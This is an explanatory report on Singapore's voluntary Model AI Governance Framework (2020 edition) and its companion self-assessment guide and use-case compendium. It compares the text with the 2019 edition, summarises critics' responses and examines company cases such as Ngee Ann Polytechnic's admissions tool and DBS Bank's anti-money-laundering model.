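# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, second edition (2020), and its companion guides

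## What is the Model Framework, and what did the 2020 edition change?

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework) is voluntary guidance for organisations that use artificial intelligence in their products or operations. It comes from the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the country's digital and media industries, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the privacy regulator. The two are legally one body because the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 gives IMDA the role of the PDPC. They released the first edition on 23 January 2019 and the second on 21 January 2020, both at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.

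Two companion documents came out with the second edition. The Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO) lists questions that a firm can use to compare its practices with the Model Framework, and the Compendium of Use Cases describes how named organisations govern their AI. In January 2026, Singapore built on the 2020 text with a framework for AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, as Crowdfund Insider reported in *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026).

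### Purpose, scope and legal force

PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) distinguishes three parties: solution providers, which build AI systems; organisations, which use them, for example to process loan applications or run a ride-hailing app; and individuals, who buy or receive the service. The framework is meant for organisations of any size, in any sector, that deploy AI "at scale", which PDPC does not define. It applies mainly to machine learning, where a system derives its behaviour from data, and less to pure decision-tree systems.

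A firm can ignore the Model Framework without legal penalty. PDPC warns that adopting it does not replace compliance with existing law, and that finance, healthcare and legal services may have their own rules. Adoption helps a firm show that it handled data accountably if someone questions its conduct under the Personal Data Protection Act. The legal commentary site Data Protection Report gave this benefit as the reason companies should apply the guidance even though it does not bind them. PDPC does not promise leniency to firms that do.

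The Framework has substantial exclusions. It is not meant for firms whose off-the-shelf software gains AI through an update. It does not propose new ethical principles or a model for sharing data. It also does not cover legal liability, intellectual property, or social effects such as those on employment and competition; PDPC pointed to a research centre at Singapore Management University as one place to study these issues. Catastrophic failure after a cyber-attack on an organisation that depends heavily on AI is also outside its scope.

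### Two principles and three levels of human involvement

The Model Framework is based on two principles. Organisations that use AI in decision-making should make the process explainable, transparent and fair. AI solutions should also be human-centric, with people's interests, including their well-being and safety, coming first in design and deployment. PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, but expects organisations to come as close as they can.

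The Model Framework gives practical advice in four areas: internal governance structures and measures, the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making, operations management (data and models), and stakeholder interaction and communication.

The second area distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human-in-the-loop, the AI only recommends and a person decides. In PDPC's example, a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition but makes the final decision. With a human-over-the-loop, the AI acts while a person supervises and can take over or adjust it, as when a GPS navigation system plans a route and the driver changes it because of congestion. With a human-out-of-the-loop, the AI decides and acts with no human override, as with an online shop's product recommendations. A firm chooses among the levels mainly by using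 the probability-severity matrix, a two-by-two grid of how likely and how serious a harm is.

### Where the changes came from

The 2019 edition was openly a draft, based on a June 2018 discussion paper. IMDA's *Singapore Releases Asia's First Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) invited public comment, pilot adoption and feedback. The Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data was to review the comments and propose improvements. According to IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020), the council's eleven members are company leaders and advocates of social and consumer interests. IMDA and the World Economic Forum also held closed-door discussions with organisations to gather reactions and practical examples.

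In the foreword to the second edition, the minister, S Iswaran, credited the experience of organisations that had adopted AI and feedback from Singapore's participation in the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group and the OECD Expert Group on AI. Iswaran (2020), in *Remarks by Minister S Iswaran at the Joint Press Conference*, spoke of extensive consultation with industry and governments. The acknowledgements grew from 19 names to 38. None of these sources links a particular change to a particular contributor, so the influence of any one of them must mostly be inferred. The one visible trace of the international work is in the annex of ethical principles, where PDPC added European Commission and OECD documents to the sources.

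### What changed between the two texts

PDPC opens the second edition with a summary of its updates to the first, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* of 2019. A comparison of the two editions confirms most of this summary, but the summary omits some changes and overstates one.

PDPC renamed two of the four areas. "Determining AI Decision-Making Model" sounded like advice on choosing an algorithm, but the area covered human oversight, which the new title describes better. "Customer Relationship Management" became "Stakeholder interaction and communication", and its content also widened.

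The 2020 edition added a supervisory role to the definition of human-over-the-loop. The 2019 definition required only that people could adjust parameters while the algorithm ran. Under the 2020 definition, a person also monitors the model and can take control when it encounters unexpected or undesirable events, such as model failure. A firm therefore needs someone to watch the system and a way for that person to step in. PDPC kept the GPS example, which suits the old definition better than the new one because a driver who changes the route is not really watching for model failure.

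In 2019, PDPC told firms to apply the matrix of likelihood and severity of harm and identify the required level of human involvement "on that basis". In 2020 it added that likelihood and severity are not the only factors. A footnote lists others: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible and the person can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful at all. Irreversible harm is a reason for more human control, while infeasibility gives a firm a reason for less, even where the harm could be grave. PDPC's examples of infeasibility are high-speed financial trading and driverless vehicles. The 2019 edition had already listed reversibility among the considerations for letting customers opt out of AI. The 2020 matrix also counts harm to an organisation that the AI makes a decision about, a change missing from the official summary.

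The technical advice grew longer and more selective at once. In 2019 PDPC told firms to consider explainability, repeatability and traceability, without ranking them. The second edition has seven measures, of which PDPC presents three as new:

- Robustness is the ability of a system to cope with errors and invalid input.
- Reproducibility means that an independent team can obtain the same results from the firm's documentation. Repeatability, by contrast, is consistency within the firm.
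- Auditability is the readiness of a system for an assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes.

The 2019 edition listed robustness and auditability only in a glossary of ethical principles, with no advice on how to achieve them. It included regular tuning, another of the seven, in the body of the text but didn't give it its own heading.

To keep the longer list of measures manageable, PDPC recommends that firms choose among them based on risk. A firm first identifies the features of its system that most affect stakeholders, then the measures that would do most to build trust. PDPC considers explainability (or repeatability, where a model is hard to explain), robustness and regular tuning essential enough to build in to some extent. Reproducibility, traceability and auditability take more resources and may suit only specific features or situations. Traceability had the same standing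 as explainability in 2019 but is now in this optional group. PDPC also made explicit that its data practices apply to non-personal data, so they still apply after a firm anonymises its records.

The 2019 advice on communication dealt almost entirely with customers. The 2020 edition adds regulators, business partners, society at large and a firm's own board and staff, and suggests fitting the information to the audience and purpose. In 2019, PDPC told firms only to request a supplier's help with explanations where necessary. The most practical addition in 2020 is a list of information a firm may need from its suppliers, including the sources and quality of training data, the main decisions in model selection, and the safeguards against bias. A firm that buys its AI can write such a list into a contract.

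The official summary overstates the change to algorithm audits, which are technical investigations into how an algorithm operates. According to the summary, such an audit takes place only at a regulator's request, as part of a forensic investigation. The annex still has a second route, carried over from 2019, which lets a technology provider run an audit to help a customer answer a regulator's request. Both routes begin with a regulator in both editions. The 2020 edition narrows the use of audits by adding the reference to forensic investigation and a sentence that normally reserves audits for cases where they would clearly benefit an investigation. This is compatible with the new auditability measure, which covers a broader range of reviews, including ones that a firm arranges for itself.

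The 2019 edition had a single company example, in an annex, on UCARE.AI, whose system estimates hospital bills before admission. In 2020 PDPC replaced that annex with the separate Compendium and placed shorter company examples within the four areas. IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020) lists the eight companies: CUJO AI, Mastercard, Grab, Suade Labs, Symphony AyasdiAI, pymetrics, Facebook and MSD. PDPC also cut a useful warning from another example. In both editions, an imaginary online shop leaves food recommendations entirely to AI because a bad suggestion does little harm. The 2019 edition added that the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain people, and that the shop should then adjust it. This was the only hint in the example that small harms can accumulate.

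The summary is also silent about tone. Across the document PDPC replaced firm recommendations with softer ones.

| Subject | 2019 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Features of internal governance | Firms "should include some or all" of a list | Firms "may wish to consider including" relevant ones |
| Risk management and internal controls | A sound system "should be implemented" | Firms "can consider implementing" one |
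| Telling people that a product uses AI | Firms "should provide" the information | Firms "are encouraged to provide" it |
| Human control of safety-critical systems | Firms "should ensure" that a person can take over | "It would be prudent" to ensure this |

The 2020 edition softens the wording unevenly. The body text now calls it helpful for departments to work together on data quality, but the highlighted box beside it keeps the "must" of 2019. Neither edition is binding, so the softer wording changed nothing in law. It does matter when a firm is said to be aligned with the Model Framework, because a firm can satisfy advice to consider a step without taking that step.

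### How far the second edition met its critics

One detailed response to the consultation is public. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"*, dated 26 June 2019, annotates the first edition paragraph by paragraph. The group included data scientists, AI researchers, academics and members of two Singapore non-profits. PDPC names it in the acknowledgements of the second edition.

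The Non-Profit Working Group on AI had the most success on the right to challenge a decision. In 2019 PDPC reasoned that if a person reviews an AI's proposal before confirming it, the result is no different from a decision made without AI, and so needs no further review. The group objected that the AI shapes the options the person sees, and that people grow complacent when they rely on a machine. The 2020 edition omits PDPC's earlier reasoning, and PDPC now advises firms to consider a channel for contesting certain categories of AI-augmented decisions that affect consumers. The group had wanted to go further, with a way to challenge other outputs such as translations and recommendations.

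The group wanted the oversight advice to cover more than decision-making. It pointed out that chatbots, search engines and image generators do not make decisions in the ordinary sense but can still cause harm, and proposed the title "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight". PDPC added human involvement to the title but kept "decision-making", and the examples still concern predictions, recommendations and decisions. This scope was narrow even in January 2020, when the foreword to the same edition cited the text generator GPT-2 as a sign of how fast AI was advancing.

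The group asked PDPC to lift two exclusions, but the second edition keeps both in the same words. The group wanted guidance on off-the-shelf AI, since many firms buy AI as a service and cannot assume that it will behave as expected in a new setting. It also wanted PDPC to address cyber-attacks and catastrophic failure. Other parts of the edition add some of what the group wanted. The list of information to obtain from suppliers partly meets the first request, and the advice on robustness includes adversarial testing, in which developers probe a model with unexpected or manipulated input. However, PDPC recommends that testing only for a subset of features chosen by risk, and it offers no plan for the failure of a whole system.

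## What does the second edition ask a firm to do?

PDPC lets firms skip the parts of the Model Framework that do not fit their business. Much of the work is therefore deciding which AI systems deserve attention, and the firm makes that decision itself in all four areas.

### Internal governance

PDPC suggests that a firm manage the risks of AI through its existing risk management, and the ethical questions through a review board or similar body. This does not require a new department for AI. PDPC calls the participation of top management and the board of directors "crucial", which is stronger wording than this edition usually uses.

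The firm should then assign responsibility for each stage of deployment. Someone has to assess the possible harm to individuals, including who is most vulnerable and how to get their feedback. Other tasks include choosing the level of human involvement, selecting models, and monitoring and documenting the models in use. Staff who work directly with a model may need to learn how to interpret its output and detect bias in its data. A salesperson who uses it needs to know its limits well enough to recognize when to call an expert. Risk controls include reports to management on how the AI performs and a proper handover when key staff leave.

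Mastercard, which uses AI for tasks such as fraud prevention, gives each proposed project an initial risk score based on the types and sources of data, the effect on individuals and the fit with corporate initiatives. High-risk projects go to a Governance Council, whose members include the chief data, privacy and information security officers, data scientists and business staff. The data and privacy officers check that the data suits the purpose, that the purpose is ethical and that safeguards sufficiently reduce the potential harm. Low-risk projects can go straight to model development.

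This keeps senior staff free for difficult cases, but if someone scores a project too low, the council never sees it. PDPC does not say who scores the projects, where the line between high and low risk falls, or whether anyone rechecks the low-risk projects. PDPC describes no such filter in its other example, the network security company CUJO AI. A research board of three senior technical staff there approves AI development and deployment, and a second group checks that models are robust before release.

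The Non-Profit Working Group on AI had asked for ethics training for engineers and a confidential way for employees to report problems, with protection against reprisal. PDPC widened its training advice in 2020 to include bias in data but did not add a reporting channel. An engineer who thinks a colleague has scored a project too low would have to rely on whatever the firm already offers.

### Choosing the level of human involvement

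A firm first weighs its commercial reason for using AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, against the risks. Its corporate values should guide this decision, and if a deployment departs from them, the firm should record why. Some risks appear only when many people use the same system. For example, if enough investors follow one stock-recommendation algorithm, they may all trade the same way and make the market more volatile.

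The firm then estimates how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, places the decision in one of the four cells of the probability-severity matrix, and chooses a level of human involvement. It should review the assessment periodically, keep a written record, and have a plan in case its safeguards fail.

PDPC works through the matrix for only one case, the online shop that recommends food. It notes that the probability of a bad recommendation may be high or low, but because the harm is small, the result is human-out-of-the-loop either way. The example therefore covers both low-severity cells of the matrix.

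The Model Framework does not specify how much human involvement the high-severity cells of its matrix call for. PDPC does not state that a human should be in the loop even where harm is both grave and likely, though most readers would probably want one there. The choice is harder where harm is grave but rare. If an AI screens medical scans and very occasionally misses a tumour, a hospital could argue for having a doctor decide on every scan because a miss might be fatal, or for supervision alone because misses are rare. PDPC gives no figure for what counts as probable and no scale of severity.

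PDPC says that harm depends on context. A wrong diagnosis in a hospital and a wrong recommendation in a clothing store call for different definitions and calculations of harm, and other factors, such as whether the harm is reversible, also matter. This is a fair reason not to set one threshold for every industry, but it does not explain why there is no worked example of severe harm. It also means that two similar firms can choose different levels and both follow the Framework.

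Feasibility can affect how much human oversight a firm chooses. The ride-hailing company Grab chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach for its trip-allocation AI, partly because the system makes over 5,000 allocations a minute. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, about 830 people would have to be checking at all times. Grab also judged that a poor allocation often causes little or no harm to life.

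Grab handles too many trips for a person to check each one, but a small team could still watch the system as a whole and take over when something goes wrong, which would be human-over-the-loop. Grab does keep reviewing its model, so the practical difference may be small. Its reasoning also considers only harm to life, and so misses the effect of trip allocation on what drivers earn.

Other firms kept people more involved. Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions meet regulatory requirements, uses two levels of human involvement in one product. A human expert decides whether to act on the AI's suggestions, because interpreting them takes legal knowledge and a mistake could be costly. Suade chose human-over-the-loop for tuning the model, because some clients would rather see false alarms and others would rather miss a few cases. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank also chose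 human-over-the-loop for an anti-money-laundering model.

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI had proposed a more measurable method. A firm would compare the likelihood and impact of the AI's false positives and false negatives with those of people making the same decisions, and use the result to set the level of oversight. PDPC did not add this to its advice.

IMDA's 2026 framework for AI agents is more specific about when a person must step in. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the triggers for human approval are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. The matrix does not account for fatigue and bias in human reviewers. To address this, IMDA now recommends pairing reviewers with automated real-time monitoring, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

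### Data and bias

The third area, operations management, covers the steps from raw data through model training to use. PDPC starts with data lineage, meaning where the data came from, how it moved and changed within the firm, and how the firm keeps it accurate. A firm can trace data backward from use to source, forward from source to use, or both. This record helps it find the cause of an error. If a supplier has mixed data from several sources, the data's origin may be hard to establish, and the firm should assess the risk of using it.

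Data quality includes accuracy, completeness, age and relevance, and whether anyone has filtered, labelled or edited the data. PDPC describes two common types of bias. Selection bias arises when the data does not represent the conditions in which the model will work, for example when developers train facial recognition only on Asian faces and then use it on a mixed population. Measurement bias comes from the device that collects the data, such as a camera with its colour filter turned off.

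PDPC recommends drawing data from varied sources, using complete datasets and testing models on different demographic groups. It also warns against removing attributes from the data too early. For instance, a firm that deletes the sex of job applicants will find it hard to check whether its model treats men and women alike.

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI objected that PDPC was mixing up statistical bias and discrimination. A model can learn a pattern accurately and still be unfair. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool learned from past résumés that men dominated the industry, and went on to favour men. The group wanted separate terms, but the 2020 edition still uses one word for both problems. One of its examples of selection bias is a traffic dataset with too few bicycles, which is inaccurate but does not discriminate against anyone.

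PDPC's example of a firm that manages bias is pymetrics, a hiring-technology company. A client's best employees take a set of game-like assessments, pymetrics builds a profile of their traits, and applicants take similar assessments for comparison. Before deployment, each model must pass the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the comparison group's. If a model selects 50 of 100 men, for example, it must select at least 40 of 100 women. If it fails, pymetrics adjusts it. The company tests again on real applicants after deployment.

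PDPC slightly misstates the rule. It describes comparing each protected group with "the majority group", but the US guidelines use the group with the highest selection rate, according to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019). Suppose most applicants are men, and 60% of the women and 45% of the men pass. The men's pass rate is 0.75 times the women's, which fails the US test, but comparing women with the male majority would show no problem. The ratio pymetrics uses compares the groups with the highest and lowest pass rates, so it would show the disparity.

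The rule is also only a rough test. Failing it is initial evidence of discrimination, not proof, as *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) notes. Measures of this kind compare whole groups and cannot explain a single decision, a limit that *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tries to overcome. Passing also does not show that the model picks good employees, which the US guidelines treat as the main standard for a hiring test. A profile of today's best performers might reproduce whatever helped them succeed in the past.

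### Technical measures

The table below lists PDPC's seven measures for the algorithm and model. PDPC accepts that even the basic ones may not be feasible for every algorithm.

| Measure | Meaning | Example of a step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People can understand how the model reaches a prediction, or how the firm uses it | Record why the firm chose the model | Basic |
| Repeatability | The system gives the same result in the same situation inside the firm | Test the live system for consistency | Basic where a model is hard to explain |
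| Robustness | The system copes with errors and unexpected input | Test it with foreseeable bad input | Basic |
| Regular tuning | The model keeps up with changes in customer behaviour | Refresh it with new data | Basic |
| Reproducibility | An independent team gets the same result from the firm's documentation | Provide files that replicate each development step | Selected features |
| Traceability | Records show how the firm built the model and how the model reached its decisions | Keep an audit trail | Selected features |
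| Auditability | The system is ready for an assessment of its algorithms, data and design | Keep one central log of data and processes | Selected features |

Repeatability is a weak substitute for explainability, because a lending model that rejects everyone from one neighbourhood is still repeatable. PDPC partly addresses this by listing counterfactual fairness testing under repeatability. In such a test, developers change a sensitive attribute such as race and check that the decision stays the same.

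The Non-Profit Working Group on AI argued that this test should have its own place, because firms need it even when race is not an input to the model. Another variable can act as a proxy, as language often does for race in Singapore. PDPC left the test where it was and added no warning about proxies.

PDPC concedes that no model can be robust to every possible change in its input. It urges particular care with models that keep learning after release, since their behaviour may become unpredictable. It also says that tests should resemble the real setting. If every worker near a warehouse robot wears a white lab coat during testing, the robot may learn to treat the coat as a feature of all humans, so testers should vary the clothing and the obstacles.

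Manoj Harjani argued in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) that AI governance pays too little attention to deliberate misuse and manipulation compared with unintended bias. He was writing about the wider debate, but the criticism fits the 2020 text fairly well. The framework has several pages on data quality and bias, but its measures against attackers are mainly adversarial testing for selected features and policies that forbid users from manipulating a system that learns from them.

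The Non-Profit Working Group on AI pointed out that the operations advice assumes machine learning and offers little for other systems, such as chatbots that run on hand-written expert knowledge. PDPC kept the focus on machine learning. The framework later proved limited for generative AI too, and Singapore issued a separate framework for it in 2024. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) asked why Singapore had not updated the existing text, and concluded that the need for a second framework somewhat undermines the generality of the first.

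### Communication and recourse

PDPC encourages firms to disclose that a product uses AI and, where appropriate, what part the AI plays in decisions about customers. Firms can also tell people how a decision may affect them and whether it is reversible. PDPC's guide to how much to disclose is equivalence, which means applying the same standard to AI decisions as to human ones. Under that standard, a firm can't use AI as a reason to disclose less, but a lender that has never explained its refusals could continue not to explain them when AI makes the decisions.

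Technical explanations often mean little to ordinary people, so PDPC suggests counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed the result. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. This doesn't show whether the bank's rule is fair. PDPC accepts that firms may withhold confidential business information and details that would help people evade fraud or money-laundering checks.

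Two companies' products illustrate this. Facebook added a "Why am I seeing this post?" feature, which shows users how their past interactions affected a post's ranking and links to controls for changing it. The pharmaceutical company MSD tells employees that its IT-support chatbot is an AI. After three unsatisfactory answers, the chatbot passes the request and the chat log to a person.

PDPC leaves firms to decide whether to let people opt out of AI, and lists six considerations: the degree of harm, whether the decision is reversible, whether another way of deciding exists, what that alternative would cost, how complex it would be to run two systems, and technical feasibility. Only the first two concern the effect on the customer, and PDPC does not rank the six. A firm could therefore cite cost to justify refusing an opt-out even where the possible harm is serious. If a firm does not offer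 an opt-out, PDPC advises it to consider another form of recourse, such as a channel for reviewing the decision.

PDPC considers it reasonable to offer human review of a fully autonomous decision that may have a material effect on a consumer, but it does not define "material". *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists the lack of penalties and of a general right of redress among the limits of Singapore's voluntary approach. Allen and colleagues also question whether such an approach can secure accountability in the long term, but note that people who are injured or lose money because of AI can still seek remedies under the general law.

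### Auditability and algorithm audits

PDPC recommends that firms make some of their systems auditable, which mostly means preparing for an audit by keeping records of the data and design process so that internal or external auditors can assess the system. This is consistent with Annex B, which ties algorithm audits to requests from regulators.

PDPC treats an algorithm audit as a last resort. It takes time and money, may require outside experts, and can produce a report that most people would not understand. It may also expose trade secrets, so PDPC suggests non-disclosure agreements. The first step is to check whether existing information, such as product descriptions and training records, is sufficient and credible. If there is reason to doubt that information, an audit can then show how the model works.

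The weakness of this sequence is that the firm writes the records that come first. If they look complete, a regulator may see no reason to go further. Annex B also gives a customer who suspects unfair treatment no way to start an audit. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI asked for specific triggers, such as a system that begins to grossly favour one demographic group, but PDPC added none. The wording may also have led some firms to think they could leave audits to regulators. Out-Law's *Singapore updates AI use guidance in digital Davos push*, a law firm's news report from January 2020, told businesses they need an algorithm audit only if a regulator requests one.

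A firm can still invite outsiders to audit its system. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a "cooperative audit" of pymetrics. An outside team examined whether the company had implemented its four-fifths test correctly and whether assumptions about the data or training could undermine it. The company's staff briefed the auditors and helped them with the code, so this kind of audit depends on a willing firm. Since 2022, firms have also been able to use AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit from IMDA and PDPC. According to NUS Law's *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*, its testing framework includes metrics and thresholds, which the 2020 text lacks.

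## How does a firm assess itself, and what do the published cases show?

ISAGO turns the Model Framework's advice into 64 questions. The Compendium describes organisations that, in PDPC's view, already follow that advice. Neither document requires anyone outside a firm to check the firm's claims.

### How ISAGO works

IMDA and PDPC developed ISAGO with the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works with governments and companies on policy for new technology. IMDA announced the collaboration in 2019 and credited over 60 organisations with contributions. The guide's own acknowledgements list 44 names (World Economic Forum, *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework*, 2020). Most are companies that sell or use AI, such as Google, Mastercard and DBS Bank. The list also includes a few academic and professional bodies, but no consumer group or trade union.

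ISAGO seems to draw on some of its contributors' own practices. It suggests that a firm consider its risk appetite, its clients' customers and its operating costs when choosing a level of human involvement. The same three factors appear in the Compendium's account of Callsign, a London identity-verification company that contributed to ISAGO. This makes the suggestions realistic, but it also makes comparing Callsign's practices with ISAGO a weak test of those practices.

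Three of the 64 questions concern the firm's objectives, nine its internal governance, four human involvement, 32 operations and 16 communication. Each question or small set of questions comes with suggested practices. Question 4.20, for instance, is about whether the firm periodically reviews and updates its data. One suggestion is to train a second model to classify records as coming from the original training period or from the present. If the second model does no better than chance, the data has probably not changed much. If its accuracy is high, conditions have changed, and the firm should review its data and perhaps retrain the main model.

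According to the World Economic Forum, firms should not attempt every practice in the guide, as with the Model Framework itself. About a dozen questions have the label "Relevant only in limited scenarios", including those on opt-outs and on having an independent team reproduce a model's results. The label makes less sense on question 4.16, which is about whether the training data represents the conditions in which the model will work, because almost any machine-learning system needs such data.

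ISAGO has no score or pass mark, and some of its questions are as easy to satisfy as the softer advice in the 2020 text. A firm can satisfy Question 1.2, for example, by having "considered conducting" an assessment of costs and benefits. This matters little when a firm uses ISAGO privately to find gaps, since it gains nothing from generous answers. In the foreword, IMDA's chief executive suggested that AI governance experts could use ISAGO to assess other organisations, but no firm has to invite them.

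AI Verify, the later testing toolkit, goes further by listing the evidence a firm should have for each process, such as a written policy on what it tells consumers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, updated in May 2025. External auditors can use the same checks on a client. In 2026 Singapore announced an accreditation programme for AI testers, according to the Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. ISAGO remains available. IMDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore*, last updated in July 2025, still lists it, and Mondaq's legal commentary *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* recommends it to firms entering the market.

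### Ngee Ann Polytechnic's admissions tool

The first volume of PDPC's two-volume *Compendium of Use Cases* covers eight organisations. PDPC did not publish their answers to ISAGO's self-assessment questions, but the account of Ngee Ann Polytechnic is detailed enough for a reader to infer several of the polytechnic's answers.

Ngee Ann, a Singapore college with over 14,000 students, admits some applicants for their aptitude and interests before they receive their final grades. In July 2019 it piloted a tool called EVA in its schools of business, media and health sciences. Applicants write two short texts, one on their suitability for the course and one on their talents. EVA analyses both texts to select applicants for interview. It also holds an online chat with each applicant, which interviewers use to prepare their questions.

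Staff had spent 470 hours reading over 4,000 applications, or about seven minutes on each. EVA needed two hours. Ngee Ann Polytechnic (2019) made this comparison in a media release just before the pilot, and promised there that staff would reread every application EVA did not select. With that rereading included, the saving was 135 hours, or about 29%. The chat took each applicant about 30 minutes. If every application led to one chat, applicants spent over 2,000 hours on it in total, though it also gave them another chance to make their case.

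| ISAGO question | Ngee Ann's likely answer |
|---|---|
| 3.2: Did the firm choose an appropriate level of human involvement? | Yes. It chose human-over-the-loop, and lecturers reread the applications that EVA rejects |
| 4.17: Did it use different datasets for training, testing and validation? | Yes. It used three sets of past applications |
| 4.18: Did it test the model on different demographic groups? | Unknown. PDPC reports no such test |
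| 5.4: Did it tell people that it uses AI? | Yes. It sent applicants an email with a video and issued a media release |
| 5.16: Can people request a review of a decision that affects them? | Unknown. PDPC describes the automatic rereading but no way to appeal |

On question 3.2, Ngee Ann went beyond the supervision that its human-over-the-loop label implies by having a lecturer decide on every applicant EVA rejects. Interviewers can still turn down anyone EVA wrongly selects. Ngee Ann therefore has staff review the rejections, where a mistake would hurt an applicant most, but this gives up most of the time it could have saved.

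The rereading was necessary because EVA's accuracy was only 76%. At that rate it would misjudge about 960 of 4,000 applications. PDPC does not define a correct judgement, but it probably meant one that matched an earlier decision by staff. It also does not separate mistaken rejections from mistaken selections, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If staff normally chose 24% of applicants for interview, a tool that rejected everyone would also be 76% accurate.

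The answer to question 4.17 is weaker than it looks. Ngee Ann trained EVA on texts by students taking O-levels, the national secondary-school examinations, from 2016 to 2018. It tested EVA on separate texts, then validated it on 2018 texts by students from the Institute of Technical Education (ITE), a vocational college. PDPC says using both groups minimised selection bias. But because Ngee Ann trained EVA only on the O-level students' texts, the validation could reveal a problem with ITE applicants but not fix it.

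PDPC gives only one accuracy figure. Separate figures for the two groups would have partly answered question 4.18. EVA did not use names or email addresses, which removed some clues to an applicant's sex or ethnicity, but a text about someone's hobbies and achievements can contain other clues.

Unlike appeals, automatic rereading also protects applicants who would never complain. But it gives a rejected applicant no way to ask for reasons or correct a misunderstanding. PDPC reports that 92% of applicants were satisfied with EVA, but they gave their ratings at the end of the chat, before they knew whether they would get an interview. The figure therefore measures how they liked the chat, not whether they thought the selection was fair.

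It is unclear whether EVA still selects applicants. Ngee Ann Polytechnic's undated web page *Virtual Staff at Your Service* describes EVA as a guide through the application process, including texts and profiling tests, but does not mention shortlisting.

### Money laundering and loans

DBS Bank also describes its money-laundering filter as human-over-the-loop. The bank already had a system without AI that flagged suspicious transactions, but many of its alerts were false alarms. The new model estimates how likely each alert is to be false. When it classes an alert as a false alarm with high confidence, staff do not routinely review it, whereas Ngee Ann's lecturers reread what EVA rejects. When confidence is lower, a person takes over, and alerts with a high risk rating get a detailed review.

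DBS spent almost two years developing and testing the model. It used three separate datasets:

| Stage | Alerts | Customers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | About 8,000 | About 4,000 | One year |
| Testing | About 4,500 | About 3,000 | Six months |
| Validation | About 4,600 | About 2,500 | Four months |

DBS validated the model by running the old and new systems side by side. Staff presumably still reviewed every alert during this period, so DBS could see whether the model would have dismissed any real cases. This is harder to check after launch. DBS tracks the model's performance monthly and reviews it every six months, but if nobody investigates dismissed alerts, the bank may never learn that one was real. Regular spot checks of those alerts would help, but PDPC does not mention any.

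PDPC also leaves out the confidence threshold, the share of alerts the model dismissed and the number of real cases it missed. DBS reports the model's performance to regulators through a dashboard, but keeps details of the model from the public so that criminals cannot use them to avoid detection. This is a good reason to hide the threshold but a weaker one to hide the overall error rate, which would probably be of little use to a criminal.

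HSBC leaves the final decision on loans to its staff. A neural network scores each application and places it in a risk tier. An employee then considers the score together with the applicant's debts, income and credit history, and approves or declines the loan. PDPC does not report how often employees disagree with the score. If they almost never do, having a human in the loop adds less protection than it appears to.

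Under HSBC's elaborate controls, a model's developer, its owner and the executive who approves it have separate responsibilities, and an internal review team validates the model before use. HSBC based these controls on 2011 US guidance for banks on model risk, the risk that a faulty or misused model leads to losses or bad decisions. US regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, the new text sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI. HSBC may well have kept its controls, but a bank that copies them from the Compendium should know that the guidance they were based on has been replaced.

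The HSBC case also shows the problem with using one word for different kinds of bias, as the Non-Profit Working Group on AI had warned. PDPC says that the review team used k-fold and bootstrap validation "to rule out any bias in the results". In k-fold validation, developers divide the data into several parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. Bootstrap validation repeats the test on random resamples of the data. Both methods show whether a model performs consistently on different samples, but not whether it treats women or an ethnic minority unfairly, unless the team also compares results by group.

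HSBC and Ngee Ann both have gaps in communication. HSBC customers can appeal a loan decision, and the bank will review the reasons behind the model's score. However, telling customers when the bank uses AI was still only a plan, and a right to appeal is less useful to people who don't know that a model scored them, because they cannot tell what to challenge. Ngee Ann's applicants knew about the AI but had no clear way to appeal.

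### MSD's model of staff departures

The pharmaceutical company MSD used AI to predict which employees in one of its offices were most likely to leave. The model flagged those at high risk of leaving, and management and human resources staff decided what to do. MSD chose this human-in-the-loop approach because acting on a wrong prediction could lead to unfair treatment, for example over benefits. Only selected leaders could see the list of flagged employees.

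To explain the model to these leaders, MSD shows them which factors matter most across the whole office and which ones explain a particular employee's score. In an illustration with sample data, two employees have the same risk score of 0.66 for different reasons, so a manager could respond differently to each. The leaders also compared the model's predictions with their own, but PDPC does not say which were more accurate.

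To reduce bias, MSD excluded demographic features such as gender and ethnicity from the model. This stops the model from using them directly, but other features can still act as proxies. If women at a company take longer parental leave, for example, the time since an employee's last promotion may partly reflect gender.

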